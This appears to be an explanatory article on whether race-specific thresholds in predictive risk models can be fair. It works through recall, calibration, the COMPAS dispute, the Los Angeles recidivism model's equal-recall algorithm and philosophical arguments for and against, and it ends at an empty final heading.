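# Race-specific thresholds in predictive risk models: can unequal cutoffs be fair?

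## Why one threshold finds different shares of each group

A predictive risk model uses recorded information about a person to estimate how likely they are to have some outcome. This estimate is called a risk score. Courts use such models to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and banks use them to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. To act on the scores, an agency sets a threshold and selects people who score at or above it. Most agencies that use a threshold apply the same one to everybody. Thresholds that differ by group are called group-specific, or race-specific when the groups are racial or ethnic.

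A single threshold will often find a larger share of the people in need in one racial group than in another, even when the scores are equally accurate for both. Supporters of race-specific thresholds point out that a lower threshold for the second group can close this gap. Opponents reply that two people with the same estimated risk then receive different treatment because of their race. The disagreement is mostly ethical and legal.

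### From a score to a decision

An agency can decide how much risk it will accept and select everyone above that level, as a judge might when deciding whom to detain before trial. Or it can set its threshold by how many people it has the budget to help. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), which presents a toolkit for auditing models for bias, describes this second approach as the usual one in public policy: the agency ranks everyone by score and works down the list until the places run out. The threshold is then the score of the last person to get a place, and giving one person a place means that someone else goes without. This is called fixed-capacity selection, or "top k" in the technical papers. For example, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built a model to pick 150 people for a Los Angeles programme that prepares social-service plans for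 people likely to return to the courts.

A case is a person who has the outcome, and the base rate is the share of a group who are cases. The following measures describe how well a selection has worked. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of cases that the model selects, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people who are not cases that the model selects. Precision is the share of the people selected who are cases. Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both count the cases selected, but recall divides that number by all the cases in the group, while precision divides it by all the people selected.

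Which of these matters most depends on whether selection brings people help (an assistive use) or a burden (a punitive use). Saleiro and colleagues give a housing example of each: assistance for people at risk of homelessness, and inspections that end in fines and repair bills. Recall matters more in assistive uses, where the worse error is missing someone who needs help, and the false positive rate matters more in punitive uses, where the worse error is selecting someone wrongly. The same score can serve both purposes. One county may jail a defendant at high risk of rearrest, while another may refer the defendant to a caseworker.

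Calibration describes the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter version, which also requires the score to be a true probability, so that 60% of the people in each group with a score of 0.6 have the outcome. Calibration lets an official interpret a score without knowing the person's race.

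### A programme with 240 places

Suppose an assistive programme has 240 places and a calibrated score that comes in three bands.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 60% risk | 200 | 40 |
| People at 40% risk | 300 | 250 |
| People at 10% risk | 600 | 760 |
| Expected cases | 300 | 200 |
| Base rate | 27% | 19% |

The expected number of cases at each risk level is the number of people multiplied by their risk. In group A, 60% of 200 is 120, 40% of 300 is 120, and 10% of 600 is 60, for a total of 300. The same calculation for group B gives 24, 100 and 76, for a total of 200.

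With one threshold at 60%, the programme takes all 200 people in A's top band and all 40 in B's, which fills its 240 places exactly. It reaches 144 expected cases, a precision of 60%. By a general theorem about single thresholds, no other way of filling the places would reach more. The 144 include 120 of A's 300 cases and 24 of B's 200, so recall is 40% in group A but only 12% in group B. Someone in group B who will have the outcome is therefore less than a third as likely to get help as someone in group A who will have it.

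The score and the threshold treat the groups the same way, and the gap comes from where each group's cases fall on the risk scale. Half of B's cases are in the 40% band, just under the threshold, and only about an eighth are above it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that any accurate score can be expected to produce different error rates when groups have different distributions of risk. Distributions can differ because base rates differ, but they can also differ when base rates are equal. For example, a third group of 1,100 people, all at 27% risk, would have the same base rate as group A but a recall of zero.

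Now suppose the programme must have the same recall in both groups, a requirement known in this literature as equal opportunity. It then has to move places from people in A at 60% risk to people in B at 40% risk. Each move reduces the expected cases reached in A by 0.6 out of 300, which lowers A's recall by 0.2 percentage points, and adds 0.4 out of 200 in B, which raises B's recall by the same amount. The gap therefore closes by 0.4 points per move, and closing the full 28 points takes 70 moves. Group A ends up with 130 places, all for people at 60% risk. Group B ends up with 110, of which 40 go to people at 60% risk and 70 to people at 40%.

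| | One threshold | Equal recall |
|---|---|---|
| Places, A and B | 200 and 40 | 130 and 110 |
| Expected cases reached, A and B | 120 and 24 | 78 and 52 |
| Recall, A and B | 40% and 12% | 26% and 26% |
| Precision, A and B | 60% and 60% | 60% and 47% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 10% and 2% | 6.5% and 6.8% |
| Precision overall | 60% | 54% |

The programme now reaches 130 expected cases, down from 144. The 70 people in group A who lost their places included 42 expected cases, and the 70 in group B who replaced them include 28, a loss of 14. In general, the number of cases lost equals the number of people swapped times the difference in risk between those who lost places and those who gained them, here 70 times 0.2.

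The rule also implies that equalizing recall loses few cases when the people swapped have similar risks. If the 70 newcomers had been at 55% risk, the same number of swaps would have reduced the number of cases found by 3.5 instead of 14. With a fine-grained score, the first swaps lose almost no cases because people just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same risk. Each further swap loses more as the two thresholds move apart.

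The three bands in the example are much coarser than most real scores, so the programme has to choose by lottery among people with the same score. Group A has 130 places for its 200 people at 60% risk, and group B has 70 places for its 250 people at 40%. Canetti and colleagues build such a lottery into their method because the scores in actual use often take only a few values. With a continuous score, the programme wouldn't need a lottery. A's threshold would rise a little, B's would fall, and each person's score and group would determine whether they got a place. With or without a lottery, some people in group A go without help while people in group B at lower risk receive it.

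When places are unlimited, the agency can raise one group's recall without taking a place from anyone. To do so it selects more people, and a growing share of them are not cases. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a calibrated, continuous score. At a common threshold of 0.50, the model missed 28% of the cases in the first group and 53% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 cut its missed cases to 27% and raised its false positive rate from 9% to 27%, making both rates about equal to the first group's. Precision in the second group fell from 69% to 54%. The scores did not change, but being selected now indicated a lower risk in the second group than in the first.

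### The COMPAS dispute

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces arguments of this kind to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. The present debate began in May 2016 over a punitive use of risk scores. COMPAS, a commercial score made by Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending. It does not use race as an input. Broward County, Florida, was using it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

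In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county and checked who was charged with a new crime over the next two years. They concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. A companion article on method, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. It reported that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had such a score, against 23% of white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, however, 48% of white defendants had a low score, against 28% of Black defendants.

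Northpointe answered that its score meant the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own tables support this fairly well. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The rates are closer at single scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* and found that 61% of Black and 60% of white defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

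Critics also said ProPublica's threshold was too low. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried every threshold and found unequal error rates across the range, including at the higher threshold the critics preferred. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported that an error in assembling the data set had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, which the complaint was mainly about.

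ProPublica and Northpointe both reported the data correctly. ProPublica measured how often the score was wrong among people with the same outcome, and Northpointe measured how often people with the same score reoffended.

### Why both kinds of fairness fail together

Within a year of the investigation, researchers had proved that no redesign of the score could have satisfied both parties. Chouldechova's version is about a single threshold and needs only a few lines. Among the people selected in a group, there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives for every case. The number of cases selected is recall times the number of cases in the group. Multiply the two, divide by the number of people who are not cases, and the result is an identity that holds for any model and any group:

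false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

If two groups have different base rates, the first bracket differs between them. Equal precision makes the second bracket the same. The groups then cannot have both the same recall and the same false positive rate, unless the model selects only cases or nobody.

In ProPublica's Broward data, there were about 106 reoffenders for every 100 non-reoffenders among Black defendants, and about 65 for every 100 among white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision and recall for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates alone therefore accounts for most of the gap that ProPublica found. The gap may still be harmful, and the recorded base rates may be wrong. Corbett-Davies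 and colleagues warned in the same article that arrests may be a biased record of offending.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't involve a threshold. They considered scores that are strictly calibrated within each group and also "balanced", meaning that cases have the same average score in both groups, and so do non-cases. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

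Suppose the cases have the same average score, *x*, in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score, *y*. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. Two different values of *p* can satisfy that equation only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1. That requires perfect prediction, with every case scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only where prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Neither is true in the 240-place example, where the average score of the cases is 42% in group A and 31% in group B.

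Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, only a perfect score is calibrated and has equal error rates at every threshold. An imperfect calibrated score can still have equal error rates at one particular threshold by luck, provided precision differs. These theorems are therefore slightly overstated when they are summarized, as they often are, as saying that a calibrated score cannot have equal error rates when base rates differ.

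The theorems allow equal recall on its own. An agency with a calibrated score can generally achieve it by setting a separate threshold for each group, as the 240-place programme did, but the difference in base rates then means that precision, the false positive rate or both must differ between the groups. In that programme the difference was nearly all in precision, which was 60% for the people selected from group A and 47% for those from group B.

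## How thresholds were set by race and ethnicity in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes misdemeanours, the less serious criminal offences, within the city. According to Rodolfa and colleagues, heavy caseloads and poorly linked records kept its prosecutors from considering a person's earlier cases when a new one came in. The office had recently created a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit to help people who repeatedly faced new cases. The unit wanted a social-service plan ready before a person's next case, so that a prosecutor could offer diversion, a conditional plea agreement or a stayed sentence, linked to suitable services, instead of the usual sentence.

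Preparing a plan takes a lot of staff time, and the unit had room for 150 people. The team built a model to predict who would return on a new misdemeanour case and used it to score 415,614 people. About 18,300 of them (4.4%) returned, so a random choice of 150 people would have included six or seven who did. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 returned, a precision of 73%. On later data the precision was 69%. Both figures come from past records and measure how well the model finds people who return, not whether a plan would have helped them.

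The programme had 150 places, so even a model that made no mistakes could have reached only 0.8% of the people who returned. The actual model reached 0.6%.

### Why the team compared recall

The programme offered help, so false positives mattered little to the team. An unneeded plan wasted staff time but did the person little harm. The false positive rate was also only about one in 10,000, as 41 of the people who did not return were wrongly selected.

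The false negative rate and recall add up to 100%, so they contain the same information, but with so few places the false negative rate is close to 100% for everybody. Under a single threshold, recall was 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group the model served best, so people in that group were 23% more likely to be found. The corresponding false negative rates, 99.34% and 99.19%, look almost identical. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) prefer recall for this reason in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, a later study of four other settings.

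The team also considered the false omission rate, the share of unselected people who have the outcome. When a programme selects 150 people out of 415,614, nearly everyone is unselected, so this rate is practically the same as the base rate, less than 0.03 percentage points lower. Comparing false omission rates between groups would therefore show which groups return more often, and the result would hardly change whichever people the office selected.

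### How the algorithm sets the thresholds

Rodolfa and colleagues needed a way to equalize recall while keeping the number of places fixed. Their algorithm finds all the thresholds at once:

1. Separate the people by group and sort each group from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down each list and work out the running recall at each person, meaning the share of the group's returners found so far.
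3. Merge the lists into one, in order of running recall, starting with the lowest.
4. Select people from the top of the merged list until the places run out.

The lowest score selected in each group is that group's threshold.

In a small invented example of the effect, ten people in group A and five in group B return, and the programme has five places. The table shows the top of the merged list.

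| Person | Risk score | Returned | Running recall in own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | Yes | 10% |
| A2 | 0.85 | Yes | 20% |
| A3 | 0.80 | No | 20% |
| B1 | 0.68 | Yes | 20% |
| B2 | 0.60 | No | 20% |
| A4 | 0.75 | Yes | 30% |
| A5 | 0.70 | Yes | 40% |
| B3 | 0.55 | Yes | 40% |

The five places go to the first five people in the table. Recall is 20% in both groups, and the thresholds are 0.80 for group A and 0.60 for group B. A single threshold would have selected the five people with the highest scores, all of them in group A. Recall would then have been 40% in A and zero in B, and four returners would have been found instead of three.

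The method works because running recall never falls as one goes down a list. The merged list therefore keeps people in score order within their own group, and wherever it stops, the groups have nearly the same recall. At this stage, race affects only how far down each group's list the office goes, not anyone's score.

The second step requires knowing who returned, which an agency can know only for a past period. The agency therefore has to set the thresholds using old records and then apply them to new people, among whom recall may be less equal across groups.

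### Recall in proportion to the base rate

Rodolfa and colleagues also considered a more ambitious rule than equal recall, under which each group's recall is proportional to its base rate. If people in one group return twice as often as people in another, the first group's recall should be twice as high. The same algorithm can do this by dividing each group's running recall by its base rate before merging the lists.

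Proportional recall is meant to reduce differences in how often groups return to court. Suppose a programme prevents a share *e* of the returns among the people it reaches. The return rate in a group with base rate *p* and recall *r* then falls to *p*(1 − *er*). If recall is equal, every group's rate falls by the same percentage, so a group that returned twice as often as another still does. Proportional recall produces a larger percentage fall in the group that started with the higher rate.

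In the earlier 240-place example, the base rates were 27% in group A and 19% in group B, a ratio of 1.43. Equal recall reached 26% of cases in each group. Proportional recall would reach about 31% in A and 21% in B, for a total of 135 expected cases instead of 130. If the programme prevented half the cases it reached, the ratio of base rates would stay at 1.43 under equal recall and fall to 1.36 under proportional recall. It would fall further, to 1.22, under a single threshold, because most of the places went to the group with the higher base rate. Proportional recall therefore does not always narrow the difference more than a single threshold does, and whether it does depends on whom the single threshold misses.

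The choice between the two rules would immediately affect who got a plan, but it could not much affect the difference in court involvement unless the Los Angeles programme grew a great deal. If the programme had reached 0.81% of the returners in a group and prevented all of their returns, a base rate of 4.4% would have fallen only to 4.36%.

### The four options

The office could meet each of the two rules by adding places or by redistributing the existing 150, which gave it four options besides a single threshold.

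| Option | Places | Cost compared with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal recall, larger programme | 218 | 68 more plans |
| Proportional recall, larger programme | 228 | 78 more plans |
| Equal recall, same size | 150 | Precision falls by 2 points |
| Proportional recall, same size | 150 | Precision falls by 2 points |

A larger programme can keep everyone whom the single threshold selected, but recall in the other groups then has to rise to that of the best-served group, 0.81%. This would take 68 more plans and reach about 148 returners in all, roughly 39 more than before. Precision would be about 68%. The additional plans would go to people less likely to return than the original 150, though more than half of them did return.

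Expansion still leaves the thresholds unequal. If the office could pay for 218 plans, it could give them to the 218 people with the highest scores. Under equal recall, some of those people would go without a plan while lower-scoring people from other groups received one. Expansion also requires 45% more capacity, and the office was using a model because it could not prepare plans for everybody.

With the programme held at 150 places, precision fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, so the selection included 106 people who returned instead of 109. *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?*, a set of slides by Ghani, one of the study's authors, presents the choice as a "policy menu" of efficiency, equality and equity, with the same 2% loss for equality and equity.

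Under the rule for swaps given earlier, a loss of three would be expected from 15 swaps between people whose risks differ by 20 percentage points, or from 30 swaps where they differ by 10. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), which tested the method elsewhere, suggests that swaps reduce precision only slightly when places are scarce because many different sets of people have equally high precision. The loss in Los Angeles was also smaller than the model's ordinary variation over time. Precision fell by about four points between the first test and the later data, twice as much as when the team equalized recall.

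### Who gained and lost places

When the programme stayed at 150 places, equal recall gave Hispanic people more of them, because the single threshold had found a smaller share of the Hispanic people who returned. The team's algorithm selected fewer Black people than the single threshold had, which means that their recall had been above the level now shared by all groups.

That common level was about 0.58%, since the programme reached 106 of roughly 18,300 returners. White people had been at 0.66%, so the number of white returners with a plan would also have fallen, by about an eighth. The adjustment thus moved help from Black and white people to Hispanic people. It did not favour minority groups in general, although people often assume that race-specific thresholds do. Equal recall would have reduced help for Black defendants even if an office had adopted it to help them more.

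Rodolfa and colleagues defend such swaps against the objection about equal treatment.

These gains and losses are based on very few people. The 150 people selected included 109 returners across all groups. If 3,000 people in a group return, a recall of 0.66% means the model found 20 of them, and a recall of 0.81% means it found 24. A count of about 20 can easily vary by four or five from one period to the next by chance, so a gap of that size might disappear or reverse on new data. The difference between white people and the best-served group is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them differently. A larger programme or several periods of combined data would give more reliable estimates.

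Equal recall is also hard to achieve for small groups. At a recall of 0.58%, the programme reaches about one in 172 returners. A group with only 100 returners cannot have that recall, because reaching none of them gives 0% and reaching one gives 1%. In a programme of this size, equal recall is a workable target for large groups, but a small group's recall depends on whether a single person gets a place.

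### How the office recorded race

The office's data had a single field for race and ethnicity, so a person could be listed as Hispanic, Black or white, but not as both Hispanic and Black or white. Many surveys ask about Hispanic ethnicity separately because the categories overlap. Here the recorded category determined which threshold applied. Equal recall mainly moved places to Hispanic people, so a Black Hispanic person could have gained or lost a place depending on how someone had filled in the field.

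Some records gave no race. Rodolfa and colleagues list people of unknown race among the groups that the model under-selected, but they do not explain which threshold would have applied to them. An agency could treat these people as a separate group with its own running recall, though they may have little in common besides an incomplete record. It could also combine them with another group. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani did this in one of their later settings, a mental health programme in Johnson County, Kansas, where they counted people of other or unknown race as white. These people made up only 0.4% of that data set, so the choice could hardly affect the results, but it would matter more in an agency that often leaves the race field blank.

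### Whether the office used the model

There is no clear public evidence that the office ever used the model to choose people. In January 2020, Rodolfa and colleagues wrote that the office was implementing the system internally and exploring its deployment. A month later, Ghani (2020) called the project "recent preliminary work" in *Equitable Algorithms*, his testimony to a US House committee. He said the system had the potential to produce equitable outcomes across racial groups if the office combined it with suitable services, but he reported no results from its use. The later study with Lamba refers to the "deployment" of a system in Los Angeles but gives no details.

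The unit is known to have run an outreach programme, LA DOOR (Los Angeles Diversion, Outreach, and Opportunities for Recovery). It serves much the same people, those at elevated risk of returning on a misdemeanour connected with drug use, mental illness or homelessness, but finds them differently. Labriola, Sobol and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR*, report that a mobile team visited five places in the city, one each weekday, and approached anyone who might want services. The office had chosen the places using arrest data and discussions with the police. Other clients walked in or heard about the programme from someone they knew. Staff then checked that each person had a mental health or substance use problem and a past or current criminal case. The programme enrolled 1,102 people between January 2020 and February 2023.

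The office's own documents are consistent with this. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *Existing Programs and Data Within the Office of the City Attorney* (2024), a report to the city council, lists who referred 50 people to LA DOOR after contact with the police. A county alternatives-to-jail programme referred 29, a court diversion programme 18, and police officers in a pilot three. The Los Angeles City Attorney's *Criminal Justice* web page still credits the Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion Unit with creating LA DOOR and several other projects, and does not mention a predictive model. The office may have used the scores internally without announcing it. If it did, it does not appear to have published which of the four options it chose or what happened to the people selected.

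## The case for adjusting: an equal chance of being found

The Los Angeles team chose equal recall for a programme that offered help, but the best-known argument for equal recall comes from lending. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) asked how a lender should treat applicants who would repay their loans.

Requiring an equal chance of being found was meant to improve on demographic parity, under which a lender approves the same share of applicants in every group. A lender can meet that rule by choosing carefully in one group and approving people who will default in another, as long as the shares match. If the groups repay at different rates, the rule also prevents a lender from approving everyone who will repay and nobody else, because the shares would then be unequal.

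Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would repay. Write *Y* = 1 for repaying and *D* = 1 for getting the loan. For groups *a* and *b*, the rule is:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group *a*) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group *b*)

The same share of each group's repayers must get loans. This is equal recall, with repayers as the cases. A stronger rule, equalized odds, also requires that loans go to the same share of people in each group who would default, so the groups have equal false positive rates.

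Hardt and colleagues give only a brief moral argument. They hold that race may be related to who gets a loan, but only through its relation to who would repay, so among people who would repay, race should make no difference to the chance of getting a loan. A perfect prediction always satisfies this rule, so a lender can come closer to satisfying it by predicting repayment more accurately.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compares rules for setting thresholds, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. At a score of 620, a common threshold for the best loan rates, 82% of people did not default on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely to meet that threshold than white or Asian people. For a lender that breaks even at 82%, a single threshold would earn 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity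 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds earns less than equal opportunity because the lender cannot use its better predictions for some groups.

### Who pays for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues also claim that equal opportunity shifts the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision-maker. Suppose a score predicts poorly for a small group, so that many members who would repay have middling scores. Under a single threshold, those people are denied loans. The lender loses little because the group is small, so it has little reason to collect better data about it. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower the group's threshold until enough of the members who would repay qualify, and must accept more defaults. Unlike the applicants, the lender can reduce these losses by improving its predictions.

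This works for a lender that can make more loans, but much less well for a programme with a fixed number of places. In the 240-place example, the agency spends the same amount under either rule, so most of the burden moves from cases in one group to cases in the other. The agency would bear more of the burden if it added places, as in the Los Angeles option of 218 plans. Even with fixed places, it has some reason to improve its score, since a better one would help it reach more people.

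Unequal recall can also have causes other than poor prediction. Hardt and colleagues compare two imaginary lenders. The first uses a score that includes the language an applicant speaks at home, which is related to repayment only because it indicates the applicant's racial group. The natural remedy is to drop language from the score. The second uses wealth, which determines repayment, and one group has less of it. This lender has to adjust its decisions by race to equalize error rates. The two cases can produce identical data on scores, race and repayment, so comparing error rates cannot distinguish them.

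For this reason Hardt and colleagues treat their rule as a way to find problems that need investigation, not as proof that a model is fair or unfair. Equal error rates can also hide earlier injustice. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* gives the example of qualifications that depend on a protected attribute such as race. A university could recognise qualified applicants from every group equally well even though discrimination had kept many people from becoming qualified.

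### Why the argument suits help better than punishment

In Los Angeles, a plan could help only someone who came back with a new case, so the people with that outcome are the ones who can use the help. For that reason, Rodolfa and colleagues consider a new case the right outcome to predict here, even though arrests are a poor measure of offending.

Their argument assumes that a plan benefits the person who gets it. They say the office should test this assumption regularly and, if it proves false, reconsider the fairness analysis. For example, if prosecutors used the plans to watch people more closely, higher recall for a group would burden that group.

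When a model is used punitively, people who will have the outcome have no comparable claim to being found. A defendant who will be arrested again cannot complain that the court failed to detain him. A defendant who was jailed but would have stayed out of trouble has a stronger complaint, which concerns the false positive rate. Lowering one group's threshold to equalize recall would jail more people, including some who would not have reoffended. The legal scholar Mayson argues that officials should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. Doing so would also make equal recall a more suitable goal.

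### Hellman on errors and past injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, starts from the difference between what to believe and what to do. In one of her examples, a paediatrician thinks it very unlikely that a baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that a man threw a punch. The juror should find him liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, where a wrongful conviction is a much worse error. Her argument about groups has five steps:

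1. Calibration and equal precision concern how strongly an official should believe a score.
2. Fairness between groups mainly concerns what officials do, which depends on how they weigh false positives against false negatives.
3. A standard for action can take the form of a required level of confidence or an acceptable ratio of errors. An example of the second is the jurist William Blackstone's view that ten guilty people should escape before one innocent person suffers.
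4. It is unfair to apply different standards to different races, as a court would if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants and a lower standard for Black defendants.
5. A large difference between groups in the ratio of the two error rates is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness.

Hellman says "suspect" because the ratios can differ even when officials weigh errors identically. Under a single threshold in the 240-place example, the false negative rate is six times the false positive rate in group A and more than 40 times in group B, because the groups have different distributions of risk. Equal recall brings the ratio to about 11 in both groups, but it requires 60% risk in one group and 40% in the other, the kind of difference in standards that is objectionable under step 4. Hellman accepts this consequence and rejects race-specific thresholds. She would rather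 make predictions more accurate and errors less harmful. Her argument therefore supports concern about unequal errors much more than it supports race-specific thresholds. Fleisher, in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, similarly treats a failure to meet a fairness measure as evidence of unfairness.

One reason for Hellman's concern is what she calls compounding injustice. Suppose Black students leave school early because their schools are worse, and leaving early predicts reoffending. If a court uses schooling to set sentences, it treats these people worse because they have already been treated badly. She gives a similar example of a parole board that counts childhood abuse against a prisoner. The prediction may be accurate in both cases, but the decision extends the harm of the earlier wrong into a new area of life.

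In an assistive programme, the same reasoning can favour a single threshold. If past injustice has raised a group's risk, high scores bring its members more help, and lowering the group's recall to match the others takes some of that help away. Equal recall would have had this effect on Black defendants in Los Angeles. The reasoning supports a lower threshold for a group when injustice has made its members' need harder to detect. For example, people without access to a doctor have few medical records and so receive low scores.

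### A hiring committee with equal error rates

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen comes closer to defending the adjustment itself. He imagines a job that requires experience most women lack because of past sexism. A hiring committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
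| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Qualified, and judged qualified | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but judged qualified | 32 | 48 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 84% | 27% |

A favourable judgment is much less reliable for a woman than for a man. Researchers often test for bias in hiring by sending employers identical applications under male and female names, and this committee would pass such a test. Few people would say that it had been unfair to men. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that these three claims cannot all be true:

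- Unequal precision does not make hiring unfair.
- Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- Unequal precision makes sentencing unfair.

He is confident of the second claim. He is less sure which of the others to give up, but he leans towards rejecting the third. So when base rates differ, he would in principle allow some adjustments that equalize error rates but worsen calibration. He does not say that courts should make them, because courts also have to consider crime prevention and political legitimacy.

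Lippert-Rasmussen defends this position against Long (2020), who argues against requiring equal false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning*. Long argues that a Black defendant has no reason to wish he belonged to a group with a lower false positive rate, because with the same record he would have received the same score. Lippert-Rasmussen applies this test to an unqualified man in the hiring example, who would still have had a 10% chance of a favourable judgment if he had been an unqualified woman. If Long's test defeats complaints about unequal error rates, it also defeats those about unequal precision.

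The hiring example shows that unequal precision can be harmless, but it does not show that an agency may use race to equalize recall, because the committee reached equal error rates without considering anyone's sex. The objection from equal risk is that, in the 240-place programme, a person in group A at 60% risk might lose a place that someone in group B with the same risk would keep. That person does have a reason to prefer to be in group B, so Long's test counts against the adjustment.

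Lippert-Rasmussen also denies that the difference between harm and benefit matters to fairness. He points out that avoiding prison is a benefit and that a job can turn out to be bad for the person who gets it. But the case for equal recall in assistive programmes does not depend on that distinction. People who will need help have a claim to it, and people who will not reoffend have a claim to be left alone, so different error rates matter in the two settings.

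### The planner's argument

In 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argued for group-specific thresholds without claiming that anyone has a right to equal recall. They imagined a planner who wants good results but also cares how those results are distributed across groups. They concluded that such a planner should predict as accurately as possible and let the concern for equity affect only the thresholds.

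Suppose the planner has decided how many places each group will get. If someone goes without a place while a lower-risk person in the same group has one, swapping them raises the expected number of cases among those selected and leaves the group totals unchanged. The best selection therefore takes the highest-risk people in each group, which means setting a threshold for each group. Making the score less accurate would only worsen the ranking.

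The planner's preferences determine how far apart the thresholds are. If reaching a case in group B counts *w* times as much as reaching one in group A, the planner should give the last place in each group to people for whom:

risk in A = *w* × risk in B

In the 240-place example, thresholds of 60% and 40% correspond to a weight of 1.5. At that weight, the single threshold is worth 120 + 1.5 × 24 = 156 and equal recall is worth 78 + 1.5 × 52 = 156, so the planner has no preference. The single threshold is better at any lower weight, and at a slightly higher weight the planner should give all 240 places to group B.

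The planner would clearly choose equal recall only if the extra weight on group B shrinks as its recall catches up. The planner's argument supports separate thresholds but gives no special reason to set them where recall is equal. Officials who use it must state how much they would give up for equity, which can stay hidden under a fixed rule.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also prefer to design policies around the results people want. In a college admissions example, they find that several popular fairness definitions would produce a less diverse and less well-prepared class than an explicit policy could achieve. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, would judge automated decisions by how they affect the distribution of welfare between and within groups. The distribution within groups matters here because a weight on group B favours its better-off members as much as its poorest.

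### Whether individuals have a claim to equal recall

Recall is a group average, so "an equal chance of being found" does not mean that every case has the same chance. When recall is 26% in both groups of the 240-place programme, nobody in either group has a 26% chance of a place. In group A, a case at 60% risk has a 65% chance and a case at 40% risk has none. In group B, the chances are 100% and 28%.

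Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticize an attempt to base equal error rates on a principle of the philosopher John Broome. Here, Broome's principle calls for equal chances for actual individuals, which equal group rates do not provide.

A defender can answer that the claim concerns the effect of group membership, and that individual chances may differ for other reasons. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) develop this view in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. They argue that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes, which might be need, responsibility or desert, should have the same statistical prospects, whichever socially important group they belong to. Some critics have described fair procedures with unequal error rates, but Loi and colleagues reply that examples using arbitrary groups do not show that such differences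 are fair between races.

Applying the principle to an assistive programme means deciding what justifies giving someone a place. If the reason is that the person will have the outcome, the principle supports equal recall. If the reason is the person's risk at the time of the decision, people at equal risk should have an equal chance of a place, so the principle supports a single threshold. The disagreement over thresholds is largely about which reason is correct.

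The first reason is more convincing when the need already exists. Some philosophers hold that fair procedure requires equalized odds, suitably defined. In their view, a borrower may be safe even though the available evidence suggests otherwise, and equally safe borrowers should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Social disadvantage tends to create such misleading evidence, such as low wealth or a degree from a little-known college. The same reasoning fits a programme to find people who are already ill. It fits a prediction of future court cases less well, because two people at 60% risk may differ only in what happens to them later. Hellman likewise remarks that what counts as an error is less clear when a score gives the likelihood of a future event.

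### Why recall should come before the other measures

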